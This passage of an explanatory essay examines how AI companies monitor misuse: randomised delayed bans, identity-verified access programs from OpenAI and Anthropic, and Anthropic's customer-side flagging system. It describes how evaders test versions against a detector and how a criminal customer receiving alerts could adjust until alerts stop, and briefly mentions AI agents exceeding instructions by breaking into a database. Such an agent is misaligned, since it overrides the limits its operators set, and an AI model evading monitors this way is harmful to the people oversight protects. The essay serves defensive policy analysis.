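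The delay is mainly aimed at people who write and sell cheats. Suppose a seller has to try 20 versions of a program to find one that the game doesn't detect. Testing them one after another takes less than a day if each ban arrives within an hour, but more than a year if bans take three weeks. He could test all 20 at once on 20 accounts, but he would still have to wait three weeks, and the company could change its detector in the meantime.

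The length of the delay should vary. If a ban always comes 21 days after detection, the player can count back to that day and work out what he did. If it comes at a random time one to five weeks after detection, he has to consider about a month of activity.

Other players have to put up with the cheats in the meantime. This is usually tolerable in a game but may not be for an AI service, because a company can't take back instructions for a cyberattack. The company should block a clearly dangerous answer at once, even though the user learns something from the block. It can delay action on the account when the evidence comes from a pattern across many conversations and the next conversation is unlikely to do much damage. Investigators can use the time to find other accounts in the same group. For an active fraud with new victims every day, delay would do more harm than good.

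A delayed ban also makes it harder for an innocent person to object, because he may not remember what he was doing a month earlier. In 2010 Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 players of a Call of Duty game over roughly two weeks because of a fault in its system. It later reversed the bans. An AI company that delays its bans should keep the flagged conversations and have someone who didn't make the original decision read them on appeal. It could do this without telling the user which conversation caused the ban.

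### Verified identity and Trusted Access

A ban has little effect on someone who can open another account in five minutes. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 partly to learn who its riskiest users are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A monitor can't determine from the request whether the person wants to repair the code or attack it.

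Under the program, people who often do risky cybersecurity work have to verify their identity to keep using the most capable model. Companies can apply for a whole team. Users whose accounts the monitor had rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex could regain access to it through the same process. Members can do work such as testing a client's defences or analysing malware, but OpenAI still monitors them and can remove them.

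Verification replaces some of the guesswork about intent, but it doesn't reveal intent. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help breaking into computer systems, of whom 990 are honest professionals and 10 are criminals. If 90% of the professionals and 20% of the criminals verify their identity, the two groups look like this:

| | Professionals | Criminals | Share who are criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 891 | 2 | 0.2% |
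| Not verified | 99 | 8 | 7.5% |

OpenAI could give the verified group much more freedom. But two criminals are now in that group, perhaps because they used stolen documents or because their organization picked them for their clean records, as the terrorist group does in *Carnival Booth*. The 99 honest people who didn't verify also look more suspicious than before. They may include students, hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

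The main benefit of verifying users' identities may be deterrence. A criminal whose identity has been verified risks prosecution as well as the loss of an account, and can't easily rejoin after a ban. These risks can deter him even if he knows the whole selection rule, so the company depends less on keeping the rule secret.

OpenAI has since narrowed the permissions. An approval for its Daybreak Blue tier covers a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product, and the more specialised Daybreak Red needs a separate approval. This limits the damage if someone steals an approved account. Anthropic has similar programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, although in the autumn of 2026 its cybersecurity program did not yet include Opus 5.5.

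### When the flag goes to the customer

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags to the customer's own security team. Anthropic developed the system after regulated businesses objected to the company keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse. They also wanted anyone who reviewed flagged conversations to be "one of their own", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers helped develop the system.

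With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated systems look for patterns across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a suspected threat produces a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

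This arrangement works well when a company has a dishonest employee. The company's security team can find out whether a suspicious test of the network was authorised, whereas Anthropic would have to guess. The team can also ask the employee to explain before anybody restricts the account. The system can also detect AI agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by breaking into a database, and the customer will want to stop them.

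Passive monitoring works badly if the customer is the offender. Suppose a criminal group sets up a company that qualifies for the service. The company's "security team" receives every alert, so the group learns which of its activities the monitor flagged and can change its methods until the alerts stop. Passive monitoring normally hides this information from evaders. Nobody outside the group can read the evidence, and Pogorelec describes no procedure for this situation.

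Anthropic still has some protection. Its other classifiers can block individual requests no matter who receives the alerts, and it can vet companies before they join. Since it can see the status of each case, it could also suspend a customer that leaves serious cases open, though a dishonest customer can mark every case as resolved.

An independent reviewer could check a random sample of closed cases. If a customer had falsely closed 20 cases, a reviewer who examined 10% of all closed cases would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. For the most serious alerts, such as suspected work on a biological weapon, the reviewer should see the case before the customer does, because a warning would give an offender time to destroy the evidence. Both measures would require customers to let an outsider read some of their conversations, which many joined the program to avoid.
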